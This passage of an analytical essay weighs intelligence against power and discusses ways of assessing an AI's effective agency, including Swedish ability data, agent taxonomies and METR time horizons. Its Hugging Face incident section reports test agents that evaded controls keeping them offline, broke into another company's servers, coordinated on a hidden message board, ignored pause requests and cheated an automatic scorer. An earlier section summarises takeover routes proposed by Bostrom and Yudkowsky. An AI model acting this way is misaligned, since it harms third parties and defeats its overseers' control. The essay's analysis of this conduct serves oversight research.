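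But nobody can calculate the score, because no program can work out K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter also reject adding resource limits to the definition, calling the addition "either superfluous, or wrong". An assessor with a deadline cannot ignore such limits, because a late answer is no use. In practice, people who use the definition look at the one world they know and credit the actor with everything that happened in it, so they again mix the actor's power with its cognitive capability.

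Narrower definitions avoid this. Legg and Hutter list one by the computer scientist John McCarthy, who defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), takes it to be skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The definition of cognitive capability used for the geologist is similarly narrow. One test of such a definition is whether it implies that the city's safety inspector becomes less intelligent when the city dismisses her. Dismissal takes away her authority but leaves her mental abilities unchanged, so a definition with that implication has counted her authority as part of her intelligence.

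With a narrow definition, the connection between intelligence and power becomes a matter for evidence.

### Can superior thinking bring the rest?

Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky are the best-known defenders of the view that a machine with enough cognitive capability can gain the power it lacks. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes skills that a machine far cleverer than people might use to do this, including strategy, persuasion, hacking, technological research and making money. Persuasion would win it helpers, hacking would give it control of computers, and research could give it tools that nobody else has. Yudkowsky sketched one such route in 2008. In his scenario, an AI system with only an internet connection works out how proteins fold, sends designs to laboratories that make molecules to order, and pays or tricks somebody into combining the molecules they receive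 by post.

Both describe *conversion*, which means using strength in one dimension to gain strength in another. Yudkowsky's route goes from thinking to money and cooperation, and then to control over matter. AlphaFold has since done much of the protein prediction, so that step, which sounded fanciful in 2008, no longer does. The step where a stranger opens the parcel and follows the instructions depends on what people will agree to or can be tricked into doing, which tests of protein prediction don't measure.

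In their 2025 essay, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue that anyone who wants to know how AI will affect the world should study power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence. They doubt that intelligence can be placed on a single scale, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They attribute human capability to technology, and think people can keep control of AI as they have kept control of other tools.

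*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies to them that if the comparison always uses a person plus AI, every improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the person, and the claim is true by construction. The essay cites chess as a precedent. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone. By about 2013, according to the essay, the human partner had become useless.

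The chess example counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about intelligence, but it doesn't refute their point about power. Engines play better than any human, yet the organisers of human tournaments still don't let them enter. Each side is partly right about whether intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. The reply is right that a person outthinks a mouse in so many respects that denying an order between them would be perverse. But the geologist and the contractor's lawyer are each better at something, so we can't say which of them is cleverer until someone specifies at what.

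Patel argues that extreme power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work with you. In his view, Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate and that government gives him a great deal of authority. Physicists, despite their cognitive ability, do not run the world. Patel suspects that games like Go and Diplomacy mislead people about this because their designers meant them to reward strategic reasoning and leave out everything else. He grants that a machine could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, but he claims that training systems to be good at coding and similar work does not bring them much closer to having those skills and drives.

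Winning trust is itself a mental skill. It can involve reading an audience, remembering who is owed a favour and knowing when to wait, none of which the Swedish conscripts' written test required. "Cognitive capability" should therefore include social understanding if the outcome depends on it. But social understanding does not cover everything Patel has in mind. A newly elected president gains the power to command an army at a fixed hour on inauguration day without becoming any better at reading people.

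Another reply accepts that the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, but denies that much follows from this. A commenter on Dwarkesh Patel's blog asked him whether Trump would achieve more of his goals with ten more IQ points, and whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president. Both questions apply the counterfactual test to an ability instead of a choice. If the answers are "yes" and "no" respectively, intelligence is a cause of power, even though the most intelligent people don't have the most of it.

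### What the Swedish records show

Adams and colleagues had scores for 1.3 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some time from 2004 to 2010. They classed companies with assets of more than 10 billion kronor (about 1.3 billion dollars) as large. The median chief executive of a large company ranked above 83 per cent of men in cognitive score, 92 per cent in the psychologists' rating and 74 per cent in height. Fewer than one in five of these executives were in the top 5 per cent for cognitive score.

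Adams and colleagues estimated how much each trait counted towards becoming a chief executive. The psychologists' rating had 58 per cent of the weight, the cognitive score 31 and height 12. This contradicts, at least for Swedish executives, Patel's guess that extreme power might go with height even more than with abstract intelligence. On this weighted combination, the median large-company executive ranked above 95 per cent of men, but more than 60,000 men still ranked above him. Many of them had become doctors or engineers, but for every large-company executive there were also more than 100 managers in lesser posts who had better traits than the median executive. A lack of interest in management therefore cannot explain why these managers remained in lesser posts.

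Pay sets these executives apart far more than ability does. The median executive earned more than 99.9 per cent of men. Large-company executives made about 12 times as much as men outside the elite occupations, and still 9.7 times as much after allowing for all three traits. Founders who ran their own companies scored slightly lower than executives of non-family firms, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. (Someone one standard deviation above the average is ahead of about 84 per cent of people.) Family owners can choose a relative whom an outside board would pass over, so in those firms ownership partly replaces ability in determining who runs the company.

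Dal Bó and colleagues matched the enlistment scores to records of more than 200,000 candidates in elections between 1982 and 2010, though only men born from 1951 to 1980 have scores. Average ability rose from losing candidates to councillors, then mayors, then members of parliament. Mayors' cognitive scores were 0.68 standard deviations above the population average, and those of members of parliament were about 0.84 above. Medical doctors scored higher than either group. Academic economists and political scientists also outscored mayors on the cognitive test but had some of the lowest leadership scores.

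According to the same study, Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, because municipalities run the schools and elderly care and spend about a quarter of national income. If they are right, mayors have more power than members of parliament but are slightly less clever. The difference is small and might have several causes, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if power closely tracked ability.

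Family background could produce both high scores and high office, so Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their siblings. The gap in cognitive scores between politicians and their siblings was 70 per cent as large as the gap between politicians and the whole population, so most of the gap remains among people who grew up in the same home. The politicians also took the tests long before they held office, so holding power could not have raised their scores. Ability, or something closely connected with it, very probably helps people win elections in Sweden.

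Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, followed the careers of 59,387 native-born men in Sweden for 11 years (described in PsyPost). Ability rose with wages until about 60,000 euros a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the average. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution, 2023). Linköping University (2023) reported that differences in prestige between high-status occupations, such as lawyer, judge, professor and member of parliament, also did not follow differences in ability.

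The plateau may not hold elsewhere. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the exercise with Finnish conscripts and found no plateau. Finnish ability scores rose faster towards the top of the earnings scale, and 29 per cent of the best-paid 1 per cent had the highest possible test score. In Sweden, the share with the highest score fell steeply among the very best paid. Terviö calls this contrast a mystery, but suggests that tax rules or differences in how hard future high earners tried on the test might explain it. His paper is a preliminary draft, and the Finnish data blur the highest wages, though he thinks this would hide a rise at the top rather than create one. Adams and colleagues found that pay among Swedish chief executives rose steadily with all three traits, which also casts doubt on the plateau.

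Whether or not the curve flattens, the groups at the top end up in much the same place:

| Group | Cognitive score | Approximate position among men | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish mayors | mean of +0.68 standard deviations | above 75% | Dal Bó and colleagues |
| Swedish members of parliament | mean of +0.84 standard deviations | above 80% | Dal Bó and colleagues |
| Swedish large-company chief executives | median | above 83% | Adams and colleagues |
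| Swedish men earning over €60,000 | mean of about +1 standard deviation | above 84% | Keuschnigg and colleagues |
| Best-paid 1% of Finnish men | average percentile | 80th percentile | Terviö |

The positions of the mayors, members of parliament and Swedish earners depend on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. All five rows cover men in two rich, well-governed countries, a limit the University of Amsterdam (2023) also stressed when announcing the study of top earners. The rows show who obtained a post or a salary, which is a rough stand-in for who could change any particular outcome.

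### A sum of four traits

It is tempting to conclude from the table that intelligence cannot matter much. Simple arithmetic shows why that would be a mistake.

Suppose success is the sum of four independent and equally important traits, say intelligence, energy, charm and luck, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the sum is √4, or 2. Someone 4 standard deviations above average in success therefore has a total of 8, and since the four traits are interchangeable, the best guess for each is 8/4 = 2. About one person in 30,000 is at least this successful, while about one in 44 has at least the intelligence we would expect her to have.

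In a country of 10 million, roughly 320 people would be at least as successful as she is, and about 230,000 would be at least 2 standard deviations above average in intelligence. Her chance of also being 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence is only about 1 per cent. Likewise, a person 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence should expect to be only 2 above average in success, so the very intelligent and the very successful are mostly different people.

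Yet the example was set up so that intelligence is a strong cause of success. One more standard deviation of intelligence raises anyone's success by half a standard deviation. Three other factors matter just as much, and few people are extreme in all four, so the most powerful people are not the most intelligent.

More generally, the expected level of a trait is the level of success multiplied by the correlation between them, which here is 1/√4, or 0.5. The same calculation can be applied roughly to the Swedish executives. Earning more than 99.9 per cent of men corresponds to about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, and a cognitive score higher than 83 per cent of men's corresponds to about 0.95. The ratio is 0.31, which is what we would expect if pay depended on about ten independent, equally important traits, including intelligence.

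### Hired minds, groups and copies

People can also use intelligence that is not their own. *AI is Not Normal Technology* answers Patel by pointing out that the powerful do acquire as much of it as they can, by hiring the physicists. The contractor in the harbour city may not know how to read a rock sample, but it can pay ten geologists. An assessment of the contractor should therefore include the experts it can hire, provided that it would listen to them, since many organisations pay for advice and ignore it.

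Patel thinks that intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who reports that IQ is only modestly related to income among individuals but strongly related to prosperity across nations. Jones's explanation is that clever people make their neighbours more productive. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain had many people like him, and Patel counts them among the reasons it could build an empire. Prosperity also pays for the schools and food that raise test scores, which weakens the comparison between nations as evidence. Trevithick's case doesn't depend on that comparison. Others owned the mines and mills, so most of the power his engine created went to them.

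AI systems blur the line between an individual and a group, a point several of Patel's readers made against him. One says that a single AI system is already a collective, since it can copy itself, pass on memories and share what it has learned, and that two machines can communicate more easily than a machine and a person. Another imagines thousands of nearly identical copies that pursue the same goals and combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's skill with people. Human groups spend much of their effort on getting members to agree and teaching newcomers what the others know, and copies could avoid a good part of that work.

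The number of copies, however, depends on the available computing hardware, which has an owner and can be switched off. Copies also share their mistakes, so a thousand of them may be no better than one at noticing a false assumption. And a thousand copies of the geologist would still need the inspector's signature. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, which would make a firm's property and contracts as important as the quality of its thinking.

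### Minds outside the human range

No Swedish conscript was vastly cleverer than all the others, and everyone from the 96th percentile upwards got the same top mark on the test. The records therefore cannot settle the dispute between Bostrom and Patel, which is about minds far beyond that mark. They do show that neither side can infer the answer from the people now in charge.

How far the results extend depends on how the traits combine. If they add up, as in the example above, a mind 20 standard deviations above average in intelligence and average in everything else would be 10 above average in success, further than any human has ever been. If success instead depends on an actor's weakest trait, the same mind would do no better than its average charm or trustworthiness allowed. Both rules would produce executives who score above average on every trait, as the Swedish ones do, so an assessor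 cannot use that pattern to decide which rule to extrapolate.

Bostrom in effect argues that a sufficiently capable mind could improve its own weak traits, by learning to persuade or by earning money. Patel in effect argues that other people control some of those traits. The two arguments are plausible for different outcomes. A system could in principle earn money from strangers who never learn what it is, but where the law allows only humans to be judges, it could not become one unless it persuaded people to change the law.

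Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that extra intelligence may bring little improvement in many fields, because so much is due to chance that human performance is already close to the best possible. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that protein prediction and theorem proving turned out to have a great deal of room for improvement above the human level, and it considers Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion already falsified or soon to be. It also argues more generally that people performing below the limit cannot tell how much of the remaining uncertainty is really chance. That is fair, but it gives no reason to assume that chance accounts for very little of the uncertainty in any given field.

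An assessor with a stated outcome can often avoid the general question by checking whether the lack of an idea is holding anything up. The geologist's diagnosis is already correct, so a better geologist would not stop the tunnel any sooner. But if the machine owner's lease contains an early-return clause that nobody has noticed, a more careful reader could show him that he can take the machine back in February. An AI system that reads contracts well might find such a clause. If there isn't one, he will have to wait until March however well anyone reads the lease.

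## Assessing effective agency

Suppose a careful reader finds an early-return clause in the lease that lets the owner take the boring machine back in February with fourteen days' written notice. Reading the clause doesn't stop the machine. He must serve the notice in the form the lease requires, hire a crew that can take the machine apart underground, book a crane and lorries, and defeat the contractor's lawyers when they dispute the clause. If each of these four tasks has an 80 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, he has about a 41 per cent chance of getting the machine back.

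Besides the idea, the owner needs effective agency. He has to keep pursuing the goal for weeks, even when the contractor offers him a higher rent. He needs information and tools, such as the signed copy of the lease and a crane. He has to get many small steps right, and notice and correct mistakes such as sending a notice to an old address. He also needs the cooperation of people who could refuse, such as the crane firm and the guard at the site gate. Someone who is excellent at reading contracts may still be bad at all of this.

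### Four properties of AI agents

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades AI agents from 0 to 5 on four properties. *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. *Efficacy* is the ability to perceive and affect an environment. *Goal complexity* rises with the number of subgoals an agent can handle and the difficulty of ordering and balancing them. *Generality* is the range of tasks and settings in which the agent works well. In the table, the principal is whoever directs the agent.

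| Grade | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Observes only | No goal | No task |
| 1 | One automated task | Small effect in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One specific task |
| 2 | Several tasks, with the principal ready to take over | Intermediate effect in a simulation, or small effect through people | One goal, pursued through a complex sequence | Closely related tasks |
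| 3 | Most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Comprehensive effect in a simulation, intermediate through people, or small in the physical world | Several subgoals, pursued directly | Several different domains |
| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances | Comprehensive effect through people, or intermediate in the physical world | Many subgoals to balance and sequence | Most human cognitive domains |
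| 5 | All tasks without oversight | Comprehensive effect in the physical world | Sets its own goals and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. It chooses its own moves, though people start the games and deal with technical faults, and its moves affect only the game. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, and 2 for generality. It has to balance safety, speed and comfort in traffic, and it moves a heavy object among people, often without being able to undo its actions. The two systems differ most in efficacy. Playing better would not raise AlphaGo's efficacy grade, which is low because of the setting it acts in.

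Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same model can have very different profiles depending on the tools people attach to it and where they deploy it. An assessor should grade the model together with its tools and setting, and grade it again when somebody adds a tool.

The profiles can mislead an assessor who has a specific outcome in mind, because they were not designed for one. If the outcome is a win at Go, AlphaGo has far more power than the car, even though AlphaGo's grades are lower. A higher grade for autonomy does not always mean more agency either. A Waymo car may ask a person for help in an unusual situation, and so finish a trip that a car without that help might abandon. The scales also leave out how often the agent succeeds.

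### Effective, moral and legal agency

A high grade on all four properties would not determine whether an agent is to blame for what it does or can sign a contract. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) classifies agency by its nature (moral or legal), its mode (individual or collective) and its locus (human or non-human). Moral agency depends on inner motives, above all intention. Legal agency is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting. It requires legal personhood, the status of being able to hold rights and duties. Some legal persons still lack legal agency, such as a newborn, who can inherit a house but can't sell it.

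The three distinctions give eight combinations, which Fourie sorts by how widely people accept them:

| Combination | Standing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral, individual, human | Conventional | An adult making a moral choice |
| Legal, individual, human | Conventional | An adult signing a contract |
| Legal, collective, non-human | Conventional | A corporation |
| Moral, collective, human | Contested | A nation that bears guilt for a war |
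| Legal, collective, human | Contested | A people that owes reparations |
| Moral, collective, non-human | Contested | A corporation with moral duties of its own |
| Legal, individual, non-human | Controversial | An animal, or perhaps an AI system |
| Moral, individual, non-human | Controversial | An AI system as a moral agent |

Something can have effective agency with any of these or none. A toddler who turns on the bath taps can flood three floors. A dormant company with no staff can own land and sue, but it does nothing until somebody acts for it. Some theorists whom Fourie discusses deny that today's language models are agents of any kind because they lack the self-maintaining organisation of living things. A model with access to a bank account can empty it whether or not they are right about the word "agent".

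Legal agency matters to an assessment when the outcome requires a legal act. A notice ending a lease, for example, has no effect unless it comes from the owner or someone entitled to act for the owner. However well an AI system drafted the notice, it would also need a mandate to issue it, which is a matter of institutional authority.

### When a group is one agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a theory of group agency. On List's definition, as Fourie reports it, an agent represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and has the capacity to act on its surroundings accordingly. Firms, courts and states can meet this definition if they are suitably organised, but a thousand residents annoyed about the tunnel do not.

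List and Pettit's best-known puzzle shows why organisation is necessary. Suppose the residents' association has a committee of three. All three members agree that the association should sue if and only if two conditions hold: the ground is weak, and weak ground is reason enough to sue.

| Member | Is the ground weak? | Is weak ground reason enough? | Should we sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
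| Secretary | Yes | No | No |
| Treasurer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but a majority accepts each reason for suing and a majority also votes against suing. The association can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the reasons and accepting the conclusion they support. It would then sue, even though two of its three members oppose suing. A group that uses such a procedure can hold a steady view that is not simply the majority view of its members, and can act on it for months.

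Peter French, whose work Fourie also describes, located a corporation's agency in its internal decision structure, meaning the chart of offices and the rules that turn individual acts into a corporate decision. Manuel Velasquez objected that actions always originate in the members, and that people ascribe intentions to a corporation only in an "as-if" sense. An assessor can leave that dispute open and ask what would happen if the members changed. If the association would pursue its lawsuit under a new committee, it makes sense to list the association as an actor. If the suit would end if the secretary moved away, the secretary is the actor to assess.

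### Reliability and recovery

Small error rates can make long tasks likely to fail. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any failure ruins the task, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. An agent with a 99 per cent success rate per step would finish a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time, while one with a 99.9 per cent rate would finish about 90 per cent of the time. Somebody watching single steps would hardly notice the difference between the two agents. To have a 90 per cent chance of finishing a 1,000-step task, an agent would need an error rate of no more than about one in 9,500 steps.

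Correcting errors can make an agent as reliable as avoiding them would. An agent that errs on one step in a hundred, but catches and repairs nine errors out of ten, leaves one uncorrected error per thousand steps and finishes the 100-step task about 90 per cent of the time. This only works for mistakes the agent can undo, so the owner can recover by rebooking a crane but not by serving a notice after the deadline.

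The length of task an agent can manage also depends on how much risk of failure is acceptable. An agent with a 99 per cent chance of completing each step has about an even chance of completing a 69-step task. For an 80 per cent chance of success, the task can have at most 22 steps.

### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent *time horizon*, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a system completes with a 50 per cent success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The best systems' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The paper attributed the gains mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

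An AI agent's time horizon is expressed in the time tasks take humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which come largely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. METR then fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to this human completion time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 per cent. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans.

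The two readings differ so much because success declines gradually as tasks get longer. METR's curve has roughly the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. The 80 per cent horizon is then h divided by 4^(1/b). If b is 1, it is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, and if b is 0.7, about a seventh. A system with a 50 per cent horizon of eight hours might thus have an 80 per cent horizon of two hours, or little more than one. METR gives no 99 per cent figure, because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

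An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours may succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If each run had been a separate coin toss, the agent would have succeeded in all six on only one task in 64. Much of the failure therefore comes from particular tasks that the agent fails every time, so retrying them does not help. The step-by-step arithmetic ignores this pattern.

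By May 2026 the tasks were too easy to measure the best systems well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In October, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) cast doubt on what the doublings in time horizon mean. Its reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

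On 20 November, METR published a new assessment of AI systems, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The assessment includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the systems do worse when a task calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, and the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

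### From test tasks to real work

Test tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, so a program can mark them. Most jobs, however, involve other people, half-remembered decisions and results that a program can't score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that, between March and October 2026, agents' success rate on the company's own research work rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. These are large gains, but success varied widely by type of task, so agents' ability to monitor a training run is weak evidence that they can launch one. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved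 launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam concludes that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do at work. He estimates that agents reach 80 per cent success on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from the test results are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, which narrows the gap he reports.

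Part of the gap arises because METR's hours are those of a capable newcomer, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the particular field may work up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. The long horizons in his comparison are also extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, so some of the error may come from the extrapolation and not from METR's tests. Even so, the companies' records are the better evidence of what an agent will finish in an office next month.

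### The Hugging Face incident

Agents that often fail at ordinary work can still do harm. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, running with fewer safeguards than its public products, could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained some private data and ran code on dozens of servers that they neither owned nor had permission to use.

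OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that faults in the test made impossible, and they were looking for a way to cheat the automatic scorer.

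The agents showed everything the machine owner needs. They kept at their tasks long after a sensible person would have given up, and they obtained access that OpenAI had withheld. OpenAI's repair of a damaged internal service in early July also wiped an earlier message board, but agents soon set up another. Cooperation made the largest difference, since the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, according to Wijk and colleagues.

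In some respects the 700 agents acted as one. They pooled information, pursued a common aim and divided the work, and one agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. But nothing bound them to a group decision. OpenAI reports that agents interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and that some refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical. By List's definition, the group was more like a single agent than a crowd is, but less like one than a firm is.

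Their power also depends on which outcome the assessor specifies. They had a great deal of power over Hugging Face's servers for a few days, but the attack gave them none over their own test scores. Most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but assumed that the scorer would check how they got it. OpenAI's version did not check, so breaking into Hugging Face could not raise their scores.

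OpenAI and Hugging Face could both stop the agents, because OpenAI controlled the computers they ran on and Hugging Face could cancel the credentials they were using. After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI began halting the test runs and later locked away the main model's weights, the stored numbers without which it cannot run. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, it learned they had already been cancelled. Under the counterfactual test, OpenAI's decision to halt the runs greatly affected whether agents kept working, but its request had no effect on the credentials.

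OpenAI could have halted the runs at any time, but did not know it needed to. It says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also reports that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of its public chatbot. Both figures come from tests that OpenAI designed afterwards, knowing what to look for, but they fit the view that agency depends on a model's setting as well as on the model itself.

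### People who knew and could not act

In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, a team inside OpenAI noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. The leaders who handled the security response in early July did not know the board existed or understand what it meant. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company admitted in its technical report that it had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Much like the geologist, the team had seen the problem but could stop the tests only by getting the information to somebody who would halt them. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern and who can stop a run.

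The outside investigators are an even clearer case of high capability with little means of acting. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They understood the agents' behaviour well enough to reconstruct it from about 1,300 very long records, but they depended on OpenAI for nearly everything else. OpenAI gave them access for six days, chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material from their report. They could publish and ask for more records, which OpenAI supplied when they pointed out gaps, but they could not halt a run or order a change. A less cooperative company could have refused to give them any records.

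### Signs of a misjudged assessment

The most common mistake is to treat success in a test as success in the field. An assessor has probably made this mistake if the evidence consists of scores and nobody can name a comparable job that the actor has finished under ordinary conditions. The comparison has to be close, as the 79 and 25 per cent success rates inside OpenAI show.

Another warning sign is a success rate reported without the consequences of failure. The machine owner gets one chance to serve his notice, so a 50 per cent success rate would be poor. An intruder can keep trying, and with a 5 per cent chance per attempt, 60 independent attempts give about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts at the same task are rarely independent, so the true figure would usually be lower, but an agent too unreliable to employ may still be dangerous.

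Some assessments of effective agency would not change if the actor lost its tools, money and helpers, so they actually describe cognitive capability. The assessor can check for this by removing one resource at a time and estimating the outcome again, which also shows who could take that resource away. Computing power was the most important resource for the July agents, and OpenAI could withdraw it.

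Assessors who judge power by permission alone can underestimate or overestimate it. An assessor who had listed only what the July agents were allowed to do would have left out Hugging Face's servers. One who knows only that the owner is allowed to reclaim his machine may forget to check whether a crane is available in February.

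## Tracing ownership and control

The retired businessman owns the boring machine, but the contractor chooses where it digs. Anyone can confirm the businessman's title in an afternoon, but finding out what it lets him do takes longer, because other people also hold rights over the machine and some of them can stop it without owning any of it.

### Five questions about a resource

To trace a resource, an assessor asks who holds title to it, who decides how people use it, who receives the income, who can exclude others from it, and who can withdraw access to it or to something it needs. For the boring machine in February, the answers might be these:

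| Question | Answer | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds title? | The businessman | Bill of sale, register of machinery |
| Who decides its use? | The contractor, within the terms of the lease | Lease, site log |
| Who receives the income? | The contractor keeps the tunnelling fees and pays the businessman a fixed rent | Lease, accounts |
| Who can exclude others? | The contractor, who employs the guard at the gate | Site contract |
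| Who can withdraw access? | The businessman from March, and the firm that makes the cutting discs at any time | Termination clauses, supply contracts |

A tunnel-boring machine wears out its steel discs, so if only one firm makes discs that fit, that firm can halt the tunnel by not delivering. Such a supplier is easy to overlook, so an assessor should repeat the questions for each thing the resource needs. The chain could continue indefinitely, since the disc maker needs steel, but the assessor can stop at any supplier the contractor could replace before the period ends.

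Some rights take effect only when a condition is met. If the businessman borrowed against the machine, his bank may be entitled to seize it when he misses a payment. Until then, the bank has the ability to remove the machine but not the ableness, and the assessor should list the bank along with the condition.

### Shareholders who own and managers who control

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means asked who controlled the 200 largest American companies outside finance. They defined control as the actual power to choose the board of directors. They classified 44 per cent of the companies, with 58 per cent of the combined wealth, as controlled by their managers, because no owner seemed to hold enough shares to dominate. For example, AT&T's largest shareholder held less than 1 per cent of its shares.

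Managers kept control through the elections that could have removed them. Most shareholders stayed away from the annual meeting and signed a proxy, a form that lets someone else cast their votes. The managers chose that person, so the board could in effect pick its own successors.

A shareholder who is dissatisfied with a company's board has little reason to campaign to replace it. Suppose she owns 0.1 per cent of the company and the campaign would cost her $100,000. She would receive a thousandth of any improvement, so even a campaign certain to succeed would lose her money unless the new managers added more than $100 million to the company's value. All the shareholders together could remove the board, but none of them gains by starting a campaign. In *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, Keith Dowding argues that powerlessness depends on collective action problems like this one.

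Later research narrowed the finding. The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin objected in 1974 that Berle and Means had only presumed that managers controlled many of the companies they studied, because they could not identify the large shareholders. In 1999 Rafael La Porta and colleagues traced the owners of large companies in 27 rich countries and found that a family or the state usually controlled them, except where the law protected small shareholders well. Identifying who controls a particular company therefore requires looking it up rather than relying on the 1932 percentages.

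### Decisions the contract leaves open

No lease covers everything that might happen to a boring machine. In 1986 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart based a theory of ownership on such gaps in contracts. They distinguished specific rights, which a contract assigns, from *residual control rights*, the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. In their theory, owning an asset means holding its residual control rights.

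Suppose the contractor could save $600,000 on this job by spending $400,000 to design a new cutting head for weak ground. The lease does not mention alterations, so the businessman may refuse to allow the new head. Once the contractor has paid its engineers, the businessman can ask for a share of the saving in return for his consent. If they split it equally, the contractor gets $300,000 and ends up $100,000 worse off. A contractor who foresees this would not hire the engineers. If the contractor owned the machine, it would keep the whole saving and gain $200,000.

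Ownership by the contractor also has a drawback. The businessman might have overhauled the machine every summer to raise its value, but he would have less reason to do so if someone else could later bargain for part of the benefit. Grossman and Hart concluded that the party whose investment matters more should own the asset.

The theory assumes that the parties cannot write the missing terms in advance. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that a cleverly designed contract can often overcome this problem, even when nobody can foresee the details. That matters a lot to economists explaining why firms exist, but little to an assessor, who can read the lease and see what it omits. The businessman has no say over February's digging, which the lease covers, but he can block almost anything it leaves out, unless the law supplies the missing term.

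### Access as a source of power

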